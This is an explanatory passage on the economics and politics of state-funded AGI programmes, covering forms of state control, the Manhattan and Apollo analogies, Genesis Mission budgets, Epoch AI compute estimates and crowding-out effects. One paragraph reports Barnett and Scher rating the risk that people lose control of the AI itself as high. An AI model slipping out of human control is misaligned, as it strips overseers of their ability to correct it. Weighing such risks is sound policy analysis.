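# Economic and democratic consequences of state-funded programmes to build artificial general intelligence

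## What is a state-funded AGI programme?

A state-funded AGI programme is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which public money, public ownership or government direction plays a decisive part. AGI is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. Governments already pay for some AI research and some of the computers it runs on. Since 2023, some politicians and analysts, most of them American, have wanted the state to go much further and buy, part-own or run the effort to build AGI. If AGI is built, whoever paid for it and controls it will influence who profits, which jobs survive and how much power a government or company can hold over everyone else.

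Definitions of AGI vary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for AI with human-level cognitive abilities and keeps "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the most prominent official call for a programme, starts from a similar idea but adds that AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what Hatz calls superintelligence. The difference matters for public funding because a programme that promised human-level AI could declare success well before one that promised AI meeting the Commission's definition.

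A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which developers need in huge quantities to train and run such a model. In late 2026 the best models work for long stretches with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been unsolved for decades. They still fall short of the commission's definition. Private companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that all three explicitly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks.

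### Five forms of state involvement

Proposals for a state role range from lending universities chips to taking over the industry. The table lists five forms in order of increasing state control.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the model | Who decides on its use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute and research grants | The state, for chips and researchers' time | The researchers or firms that train it | The owner, within the terms of the grant | A public cloud for academics |
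| Procurement and guaranteed purchases | Investors fund the work; the state pays for what it orders | Usually the company | The company, with the state's rights set by contract | Multiyear federal contracts with AI companies |
| Public stake | Investors, with the state or a public fund among them | The company, which the public part-owns | Managers, subject to shareholders' rights | The US government's shares in the chipmaker Intel |
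| Public-private partnership | The state and companies together | A joint body, or the companies on agreed terms | The partners, under their agreement | A US-led project with allied countries, so far only a proposal |
| Centralised project or nationalisation | The state | The state | The government | The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb |

Paying for an AI model, owning it and deciding how it is used can be separate, so a government may do one without the others. A government that buys AI services is a customer, and its supplier may object to some uses. Early in 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over the military use of AI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, that dispute brought the question of state control from specialist circles to public attention. Owning shares does not necessarily give a government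 control either. The US government took a stake in Intel in 2025, as a speaker recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, but Intel's managers still run the company. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, describes ways the US government could exert control over AI companies, and it also distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it.

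A state can also control AGI development without owning the developers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a single project under the direct control of the US government, and notes that a state with a monopoly on the necessary compute could in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models. The allied partnership in the table could have much the same result. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, while private developers would join it instead of training their own frontier models. By the paper's own estimate, this would reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The partnership would then be hard to distinguish from a centralised project, the term for a single government-directed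 effort that absorbs or replaces a country's leading developers.

Writers use "nationalisation" in different senses. Cheng and Katzke reserve "total nationalization" for full state ownership and control, and use "soft nationalization" for a gradual build-up of government influence over companies that stay private. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies "soft" to public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the large AI companies. Export controls or security rules would count as soft nationalisation under Cheng and Katzke's definition, but probably not under Thierer's.

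### How the proposal arose

The consultant Alex Leader made an early proposal for a state-funded AGI programme in December 2023, shortly after a boardroom struggle at OpenAI. In *Charting a New Course*, Leader (2023) argued that elected governments should lead the development of such a consequential technology, not just regulate it, and called for a National AGI Development Agency. Leader hoped to combine the intensity of the Manhattan Project with the public appeal of the Apollo moon programme and the decentralised research behind ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

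Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set the terms of the debate in June 2024 with *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is more a forecast than a recommendation. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be in charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In late 2026 the labs remain separate and private, although the period he named has not ended.

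Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea the first of its 32 recommendations. All twelve members voted for the report. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would gain authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI suppliers a "DX rating", which obliges them to fill rated orders ahead of others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite its name, the proposal therefore belongs in the procurement row of the table. Kuiken pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo also relied on contracts with industry, but a contract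 can give either party control of the result. According to a December 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post, Chrysler and DuPont worked on the bomb for a state that owned the enterprise, whereas in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, the government is merely a tenant of the technology companies.

The main alternative to the Manhattan Project as a model is the Apollo programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that the United States should lead in AGI but think the commission chose the wrong precedent. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one device, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and its guidance and propulsion technology later served many purposes. The two cost about the same share of US gross domestic product.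 Chessen and Martell put it at about 0.4% a year, or some $100 billion today, while Barnett and Scher put it at about half a percent in the peak years. Chessen and Martell fear that secrecy could damage public trust. They cite nuclear power, which lost public confidence in the United States despite causing, by their count, only 11 deaths there in 70 years.

The Apollo alternative is much broader than an effort to train a model. It would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, pay for research that companies neglect, assemble national data sets, expand electricity supply and conduct diplomacy with China. Most of these activities belong in the first row of the table. A government could carry out the whole programme without owning a frontier model, so the Manhattan and Apollo proposals differ partly in what the government would buy.

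### What supporters and sceptics argue

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough for a state programme. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals a copy has the model. Using RAND's scale of security levels, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that companies could protect themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year and against highly sophisticated ones within two or three. The top level, needed against attacks by the most capable states, generally takes years of investment and a partnership with government. Security is the best-supported argument for state involvement, but it justifies less than Aschenbrenner claims. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that government experts test companies' defences and that both sides fund long-term security research, and neither step requires merging the labs. A merger would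 not guarantee secrecy either. Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that rivals would stay close behind an AI project with equally tight security.

The race with China persuades more politicians. Kuiken argues that the United States must move first, and says he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. This assumes that a national programme would extend the American lead, which depends on how China responds. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want an international halt to frontier development, expect a declared national project to alarm other countries and possibly draw China into an arms race or sabotage. Chessen and Martell add that a contest to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which planned 150 new nuclear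 reactors between 2020 and 2035.

Supporters also want to pool resources. Several American companies now compete for the same chips and scientists, and Aschenbrenner would combine them all in one project. According to the allied-partnership plan, a project with a clear lead would also have less reason to cut corners on safety, though it would be more bureaucratic than the market.

Public control is the reason that has support across party lines. Aschenbrenner, a self-described believer in the private sector, finds it absurd that a chief executive might command a technology with military power comparable to a nuclear arsenal. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likewise calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful because it draws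 attention to the danger of one person making such decisions. But the president has sole authority to launch American nuclear weapons, so transferring AI to the state might still leave one person in control.

Sceptics first object that AGI is a poorly defined goal. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when a bomb exploded, and Apollo's engineers knew when astronauts walked on the moon. AGI has no comparable test, as the commission's own two-part definition shows, and nobody knows how much compute it will take. Barnett and Scher say a national project could fail if current methods never reach human level or need more compute than the United States owns. This objection applies to the Apollo analogy as much as to the nuclear one.

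Chessen and Martell next argue that AI, unlike a bomb, which does one thing, is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy in the way electricity is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference makes the nuclear analogy an unsound basis for policy. Chessen and Martell conclude from it that the advantage goes to the country that applies AI most widely, and that the search for a "wonder weapon" is a mistake. Armies, after all, depend on electricity and steel without owning the industries that supply them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a more moderate conclusion from the same history, that states do take control of the military uses of powerful technologies, whoever invented them, but seldom seek to own the underlying science.

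The sceptics' last main argument is that private investors already fund AI, whereas no private market was financing atomic bombs in 1942. *Soft Nationalization* counted more than $1 trillion in private funding behind frontier AI by 2024, with tens of thousands of people at work, and judged a government takeover legally, politically and practically unlikely. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees this private investment as the real difference from the 1940s. Winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash, but investors have staked so much on AI that a government which stopped or seized the industry would also be intervening in the financial system. Thierer objects that competing firms find out which ideas work, and that officials who chose among those ideas in advance would lose that information.

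Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. Hatz argues that an analogy can show which policies to avoid as well as which to adopt, so it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study the Manhattan Project, but not to copy it.

### Why the form and the counterfactual decide the answer

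Much of the disagreement about state-funded AGI programmes comes from people judging different kinds of programme. For example, public compute might add competitors by letting a university or small firm train models it could not otherwise afford, while a centralised project removes competitors. Claims about how state funding affects competition, jobs, profits or political power are therefore of little use unless they specify the form of programme.

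The effects of a programme also depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and has AGI in 2030. If private companies would have built an equivalent system in 2031, the programme's net effect is one year of earlier use, plus whatever difference public control makes, minus what the same chips and scientists would have produced elsewhere. If the companies would have finished in 2030 anyway, the case for the programme depends entirely on who owns the system, how well they guard it and what they do with it. Economists call the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without public money its additionality. AGI already attracts so much private capital that a programme's additionality could be small even if it achieves its goals.

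Barnett and Scher compare the dangers of a US national project with those of a "Light-Touch" world in which companies continue much as now. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under Light-Touch, because a national project would let fewer people obtain dangerous capabilities. They rate the risks of war and of a harmful regime becoming entrenched as high under the national project and medium under Light-Touch. They rate the risk that people lose control of the AI itself as high in both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour neither path, but they show that a programme can look better than the same baseline on one danger and worse on another.

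The private industry against which a state programme is compared may change. Barnett and Scher doubt that light-touch policy can last, because they expect governments to intervene more as AI gains military and economic importance. If they are right, a centralised project should be compared with a private industry under much stricter rules than today's. Investors could also withdraw. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them, and separating product development from running the computers. Nationalising them at that point would displace little private money, far less than at the height of their success.

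## What have governments funded so far, and what would the frontier cost?

The United States has no state programme to build AGI. The closest is the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific research with AI, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Like the proposals for an AGI programme, it drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Its budget, which shows how much the American government has so far been willing to pay for AI, is tiny compared with the cost of the most capable models.

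### How the Genesis Mission works

The Department of Energy leads the mission through its 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The mission aims to double "the productivity and impact of American research and innovation" within a decade, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which would take growth of about 7% a year. The budget request includes no measure of research productivity, so it will be hard to tell whether the mission has met its goal.

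The department is mainly building a shared platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers and experimental facilities with data sets and AI models, and giving grants to research teams that use AI on a list of national problems, such as commercial fusion and the extraction of critical minerals. In July 2026 it chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Companies are much more often partners than leaders, partly because the department required large teams to include a private partner. The projects involve 157 companies and 142 universities.

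The biggest grant in that round pays $60 million over three years for AI that would help nuclear plants open sooner and run more cheaply. A further round in October included 12 second-phase grants worth $159 million and brought the first-year total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One funded team will simulate a fusion device in detail to improve how it runs, another will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will design chips that survive in space.

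By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, a total that covers several years. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), lists some of the amounts. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million across the next few years, and the Energy Department put more than $250 million into the July grants. These total about $1.9 billion, which leaves some $3 billion for other agencies and programmes.

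Companies contribute mostly in kind. In October 2026 eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million of this, and OpenAI $200 million. The total probably overstates what the companies are giving up. A credit worth $1 million at list price may cost the donor much less to provide, especially if its machines would otherwise stand idle. It may also win the donor a customer, because scientists who build their methods around one company's model will probably want to keep using it when the credits run out.

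### New money and old money

Whether Genesis adds to American research or only relabels it depends on where the public money comes from. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of it comes from the Energy Department's regular appropriations, including money for work that the department's Office of Science was already funding. A 2025 budget law added new money, $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, which together make up about a twentieth of the $5 billion.

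For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run Genesis and had received nothing in earlier budgets. The office would spend the money mostly on supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) traces the money to the infrastructure law passed under President Biden, so it would not be a new appropriation.

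The same request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, to $7.14 billion. Zhang (2026) found that research funding would fall in most of the office's divisions, with deep cuts to Earth and environmental research. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the total for all the offices under the department's science chief at $8.38 billion, an increase of only $116 million. The White House was therefore proposing mainly to shift research spending towards AI, with only a small increase in the total.

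Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee proposed a 1% increase for the Office of Science instead of the cut and, according to AIP, asked for a briefing on how much support Genesis would need in future. A Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three of the department's offices. In early December 2026, the two chambers had not agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

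In an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. He told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding" and cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. When an overall budget barely grows, more money for Genesis means less for other research, which explains the complaint, but the budget figures do not show that anyone misused money. Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged on the day of the $5 billion announcement that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

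### Why Genesis is not an AGI programme

The October grants pay scientists to apply AI to particular problems in physics, biology and engineering, although the department announced them as advancing "Super Intelligence for science", a phrase that sounds close to AGI. In Nuwer (2026), *Darío Gil*, an interview for Scientific American, Gil compares AI and quantum computers to telescopes and microscopes. Genesis is meant to give scientists better instruments rather than to build a system that could do their job, which is what an AGI programme would try to do.

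The government is also not trying to own the leading models. Grant winners use models and software from industry partners, so the companies that build frontier models keep them and decide how to develop them. Of the five forms of state involvement, Genesis is mostly public compute and research grants, with some features of a partnership. It could double research productivity even if nobody builds AGI, and companies could build AGI without its help. The government may take a larger role in developing models, since the department invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026 and its new supercomputers could train models as well as run them. At present budgets, neither would put a federal laboratory among the leading developers.

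Washington presents Genesis as part of a wider competition with China, as Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The Chinese state instead spends largely through investment funds that take shares in companies. According to business registrations, the third phase of its national semiconductor fund started in May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI industry fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The AI fund alone is larger than the agencies' commitments to Genesis. But both funds will invest over many years and expect a return, and the semiconductor fund supports the whole chip industry, so neither figure is comparable to a yearly research budget. The funds are stronger evidence that China is building up an industry than that it is running a single project to reach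 AGI.

### What an "AI Manhattan Project" could build

The best-known estimate of what a much larger American effort could achieve comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (July 2025) imagined a project started by the US government that pools the private sector's chips and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed political support and funding to see what physical limits would remain, and were not recommending or predicting such a project.

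At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. Berg and Ho estimate that NASA took about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Chessen and Martell give 0.4% for both programmes. Their Apollo figure is lower because Berg and Ho count NASA's entire budget at its peak.

To turn money into computing power, Berg and Ho count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. They start from Nvidia's H100 chip, which in 2025 delivered about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. They then assume that the government spends the same sum every year for three years, that 80% of it goes on hardware, and that each year's chips do 30% more per dollar than the last. All the chips work on one model for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, with less precise arithmetic that doubles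 their output. If *B* is the annual budget in dollars, the training run is:

*C* = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × *B* × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (100 × 86,400) × 0.4 × 2

An Apollo-sized budget would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho also made a second estimate, based on how many chips they projected American companies would buy regardless of any public budget. They expected companies to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, enough for the equivalent of 27 million H100s in total. A single project with all of these chips could complete a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 500 times the compute used for Grok 3, the largest known model at the time, and about 10,000 times that used for GPT-4.

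The two methods give nearly the same result because an Apollo-sized budget is about what the companies were already expected to spend. The US government could match the whole industry's chip purchases only by spending as much on AI as it did on the Apollo programme.

The result scales in proportion to the budget, *B*, so the table also includes budgets of 0.5% and 1% of GDP. Its last column compares each run with a trend in which the largest run grows fourfold every year, starting from Grok 3 in mid-2025.

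| Scenario | Annual spending | Training run by end of 2027 | Multiple of Grok 3 | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of GDP (Manhattan peak) | $122 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 150 | 1.1 years |
| 0.5% of GDP | $153 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 185 | 1.3 years |
| 0.8% of GDP (Apollo peak) | $244 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 300 | 1.6 years |
| 1% of GDP | $305 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 370 | 1.8 years |
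| All projected private chips in one project | $230 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 500 | 2.0 years |

The bottom row reproduces Berg and Ho's conclusion that a national project could bring compute scaling forward by about two years. The rows above it show that extra spending saves little time. On a trend that quadruples every year, doubling the budget from 0.5% to 1% of GDP would cost a further $458 billion over three years and bring the same training run forward by only six months.

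Pooling chips matters at least as much as spending. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute without any new purchases. That alone is worth about a year. A government can get this part of the gain only by merging or commandeering the companies' computing resources, as in a centralised project. Grants, ordinary procurement and minority shareholdings would leave the chips divided among competitors.

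Electricity turned out to be less of an obstacle than chips. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of it to one place under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. But the estimate relies heavily on better hardware. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 27 million actual H100s would need some 34 gigawatts. Berg and Ho reach 7.4 by assuming, among other things, that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. If efficiency improved more slowly, power could become a bigger obstacle than chips.

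They also give several reasons why the estimate could be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project while cutting off its supply of chips. Such large purchases would push up prices. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before a huge one, and money cannot shorten that work much. Even if everything went to plan, the result would be a very large training run, which might still fall short of AGI.

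### What each generation of models costs

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, estimates the cost of successive generations of frontier models, using OpenAI's GPT series as labels. It separates the cost of one training run from that of the cluster, the connected chips on which the run takes place. A cluster costs about ten times as much as a run because its owner can reuse it for other work.

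| Generation | One training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

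The figures are in 2023 dollars, and those for later generations are predictions. Each step since GPT-3 has multiplied the cost by ten. The labels refer to these steps in cost, so OpenAI's models with the same names may not match them.

Belfield expected a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP to be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips drawing 5 gigawatts, after a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Berg and Ho describe much the same machine, but completed two or three years sooner. Their Apollo-sized project would spend $732 billion over three years, well within the range in the GPT-7 row.

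The table also supports an argument for public funding. Belfield thought that a company building a GPT-7 cluster would be risking its future, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably be beyond any company and require a state. A group of allied governments could split the cost, and would probably borrow to cover it. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, an American-led project with allied partners. He puts its initial cost at $400 billion, and it became notorious for delays and overspending. If an AI project overran as badly, a government that had budgeted for one generation could end up paying the price of the next.

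How strong this argument is depends on when private money runs out. Companies can build up to a trillion-dollar cluster year by year, paying for part of each addition with revenue from the last. On Berg and Ho's projection, American companies would together buy nearly $700 billion of AI hardware in three years without a national project. That sum is spread over several firms, so any one of them might not be able to afford a GPT-8 cluster, but it suggests that a state would be essential only at the very top of Belfield's table, if at all.

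### Public commitments beside private spending

The next table compares the public sums with Berg and Ho's projection of $230 billion a year in private hardware spending. It also shows which generation's cluster each sum could buy if all of it were spent on chips and buildings.

| Public sum | Amount | Share of one year's projected private spending | Cluster it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate's proposed Genesis ceiling, 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.2% | GPT-4 |
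| White House request for the new AI office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.5% | GPT-5 |
| Agencies' Genesis commitments, over several years | $5 billion | 2.2% | GPT-5 |
| 0.5% of GDP for one year | $153 billion | 66% | GPT-7 |
| 1% of GDP for one year | $305 billion | 133% | GPT-7 |

The comparison makes Genesis look relatively larger than it is, because it sets several years of public commitments, mostly for research rather than chips, against one year of private purchases. Even so, the agencies' money comes to little more than 2% of what companies were expected to spend. A programme at 0.5% of GDP would cost about 30 times as much in a single year as the agencies have committed to Genesis in total. No appropriation now before Congress is close to that amount, and lawmakers have just refused to provide $1.2 billion.

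The $230 billion figure is a projection from mid-2025, and actual spending may be higher. If companies now spend twice that, the agencies' commitments fall to about 1% of a year's private spending. A programme at 1% of GDP would then cost about a third less than the industry spends, rather than a third more.

### Would a national project still gain two years?

Berg and Ho's hypothetical project would have bought chips for three years before the end of 2027. Nobody started it, and barely one year is left. By their formula, a government that began buying in January 2027 with an Apollo-sized budget could afford a training run of only about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by December, even if every chip arrived in time. That run would be about one year ahead of the old trend, instead of the two years projected for the original project.

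Building the data centres would also still be a huge task. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A project that trained its model at one site, as Berg and Ho assume, would need almost eight times as much power. Splitting the training between sites would reduce the power needed at each one but make the training harder to coordinate.

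Meanwhile, private companies have kept buying AI chips. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, as Berg and Ho assume, spending has almost doubled each year. A fixed public budget therefore buys a smaller advantage with each year of delay.

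If a project has *m* times the compute of its largest rival, and the rival's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the project's lead in years is ln *m* / ln *g*. Suppose the government sets up a separate project and leaves the companies alone. On Berg and Ho's figures, the largest private developer accounts for perhaps $50 billion of the $230 billion, so $244 billion of public money would buy almost five times that developer's compute, a lead of 1.1 years if *g* is 4. If private spending doubles, the same public budget buys only 2.4 times as much compute as the largest developer has, and the lead shrinks to about eight months.

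Pooling the companies' chips does not lose value in this way, since the pool grows with private spending. It could be worth more than Berg and Ho thought. Combining chips to get 4.5 times as much compute is worth 1.1 years of the rival's growth if the rival's compute grows fourfold annually, but 1.6 years if that slows to 2.5-fold. This assumes the chips are still spread among companies much as they were in 2025. If one company has pulled ahead, adding the others' chips to its own would increase its compute by a smaller factor.

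If a state project started now, public money alone would bring AGI forward by less than two years. An Apollo-sized budget might once have brought it forward by more than a year, but it would make less difference now that private industry is larger. A government in a hurry would gain more time by merging the companies than by outspending them, but this would end the competition between them.

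## What would a programme do to competition and private investment?

Public spending can displace private investment (crowding out) or attract more of it (crowding in). A state AGI programme could do both at once, for example by taking chips from one company while training engineers who later join another. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how scarce the programme's inputs are and how much of its knowledge it shares. The effect on competition depends more on whom the government pays, since it could buy from many companies, back a few favourites or merge them all.

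### How public money displaces private money

A government that borrows to pay for a programme competes with companies for investors' savings. If this raises interest rates, some private projects will no longer be worthwhile. The effect would probably be small for the United States, because even an Apollo-sized programme would cost only 0.8% of GDP and the government borrows from investors worldwide. Shortages of chips, electricity and researchers are a bigger problem, because a government cannot borrow these as it can money.

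Suppose factories can make 10 million AI chips a year and need two years to add capacity. Companies have $250 billion a year to spend on chips, so each chip costs $25,000. The government then starts spending $125 billion a year of its own. Until the factories expand, buyers are spending $375 billion a year on the same 10 million chips, so the price rises to $37,500. The government gets 3.3 million chips a year and the companies get 6.7 million, down from 10 million, although they spend as much as before. Chipmakers collect an extra $125 billion a year for the same output.

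The table shows how the result changes if factories can respond.

| Chip supply | Price | Government's chips | Companies' chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the public order | $25,000 | 0 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Fixed | $37,500 | 3.3 million | 6.7 million | 10 million |
| Grows by a fifth | $31,250 | 4 million | 8 million | 12 million |
| Grows to meet all demand at the old price | $25,000 | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million |

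In the last row, the public order displaces no private purchases. A programme could therefore crowd out private purchases for only two years, especially if chipmakers trusted the government to keep buying and built new factories. But AI advances quickly, and a company that lost a third of its chips during those two years might not catch up.

The government could also avoid the bidding by giving its orders priority under a DX rating. If supply were fixed and it paid the old price, its $125 billion would buy 5 million chips and leave only 5 million for companies. Priority makes a programme cheaper for taxpayers but displaces more private investment.

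Private data centres already cause shortages in other industries. *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026) cites a warning in the Institute for Supply Management's December 2025 survey of American manufacturers that large data-centre programmes were "absorbing and reducing availability of resources for other sectors". A public programme would make these shortages worse only if it increased total construction, not if it took over data centres that companies would have built anyway.

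The supply of researchers is harder to increase than the supply of chips, because training a researcher takes years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to show that government research spending raises scientists' pay, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Salaries make up most research spending, so part of any budget increase pays the same people more for the same work. Goolsbee calculated that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30 to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no public money, so they do less research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that American policy had erred for years by subsidising the demand for scientists without checking whether universities could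 train more.

### How public money attracts private money

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) describes several ways in which public research money can increase private research. It may pay for a laboratory or a skill that a company can also use for commercial work, making an otherwise unprofitable project profitable. Discoveries may spread to other companies in the industry. Public money may also let a company start work on a good idea when it cannot borrow.

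People carry knowledge between employers too. NASA's chief economist, Alexander MacDonald, suggests in a NASA handbook on commercial space that the agency's indirect help to the industry, including staff who take their experience to private companies, may matter as much as its direct support. An AGI programme would at first recruit its experts from the leading AI companies, and would benefit those companies only when people returned or when it trained newcomers.

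A promise to buy can also encourage investment, because a company with a guaranteed customer can build a factory it could not otherwise justify. According to Glickman, Kak and Myers West, the American military planned and funded early semiconductor manufacturing and bought almost all the output, long before chips had a large civilian market. The leading AI companies already have plenty of paying customers, so a guarantee would do more for a supplier of something only the state wants, such as very secure data centres.

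### What happened in earlier research drives

Three studies of past public research programmes measured what happened to the private economy, and they disagree about how much it gained.

Moretti and colleagues studied how publicly funded defence research affects private research spending. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already booming or failing, so simply comparing industries with and without public money would be misleading. The researchers therefore used changes in national defence budgets, which depend mainly on wars, attacks and elections. When a defence research budget grows, aerospace gains much more than textiles, whatever the commercial prospects of either. The researchers predicted each industry's gain from the national budget and the industry's fixed share of it, then looked at private research spending the following year. Their data cover 26 industries in 26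 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009.

Moretti and colleagues found that 10% more government-funded research in an industry led to about 5% more privately funded research. At the average levels in their data, $1 of public money attracted $6 of private money. In a separate sample of French companies, €1 attracted only €0.85 from the company that received it, possibly because the industry figures also include the response of other companies. They estimate that private research spending in the United States is $85 billion higher than it would be if the government funded no defence research.

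The $6 figure is easy to misuse. The study estimates a percentage effect, and the effect in dollars depends on how large private research already is:

private dollars attracted per public dollar ≈ 0.52 × (private research ÷ public research)

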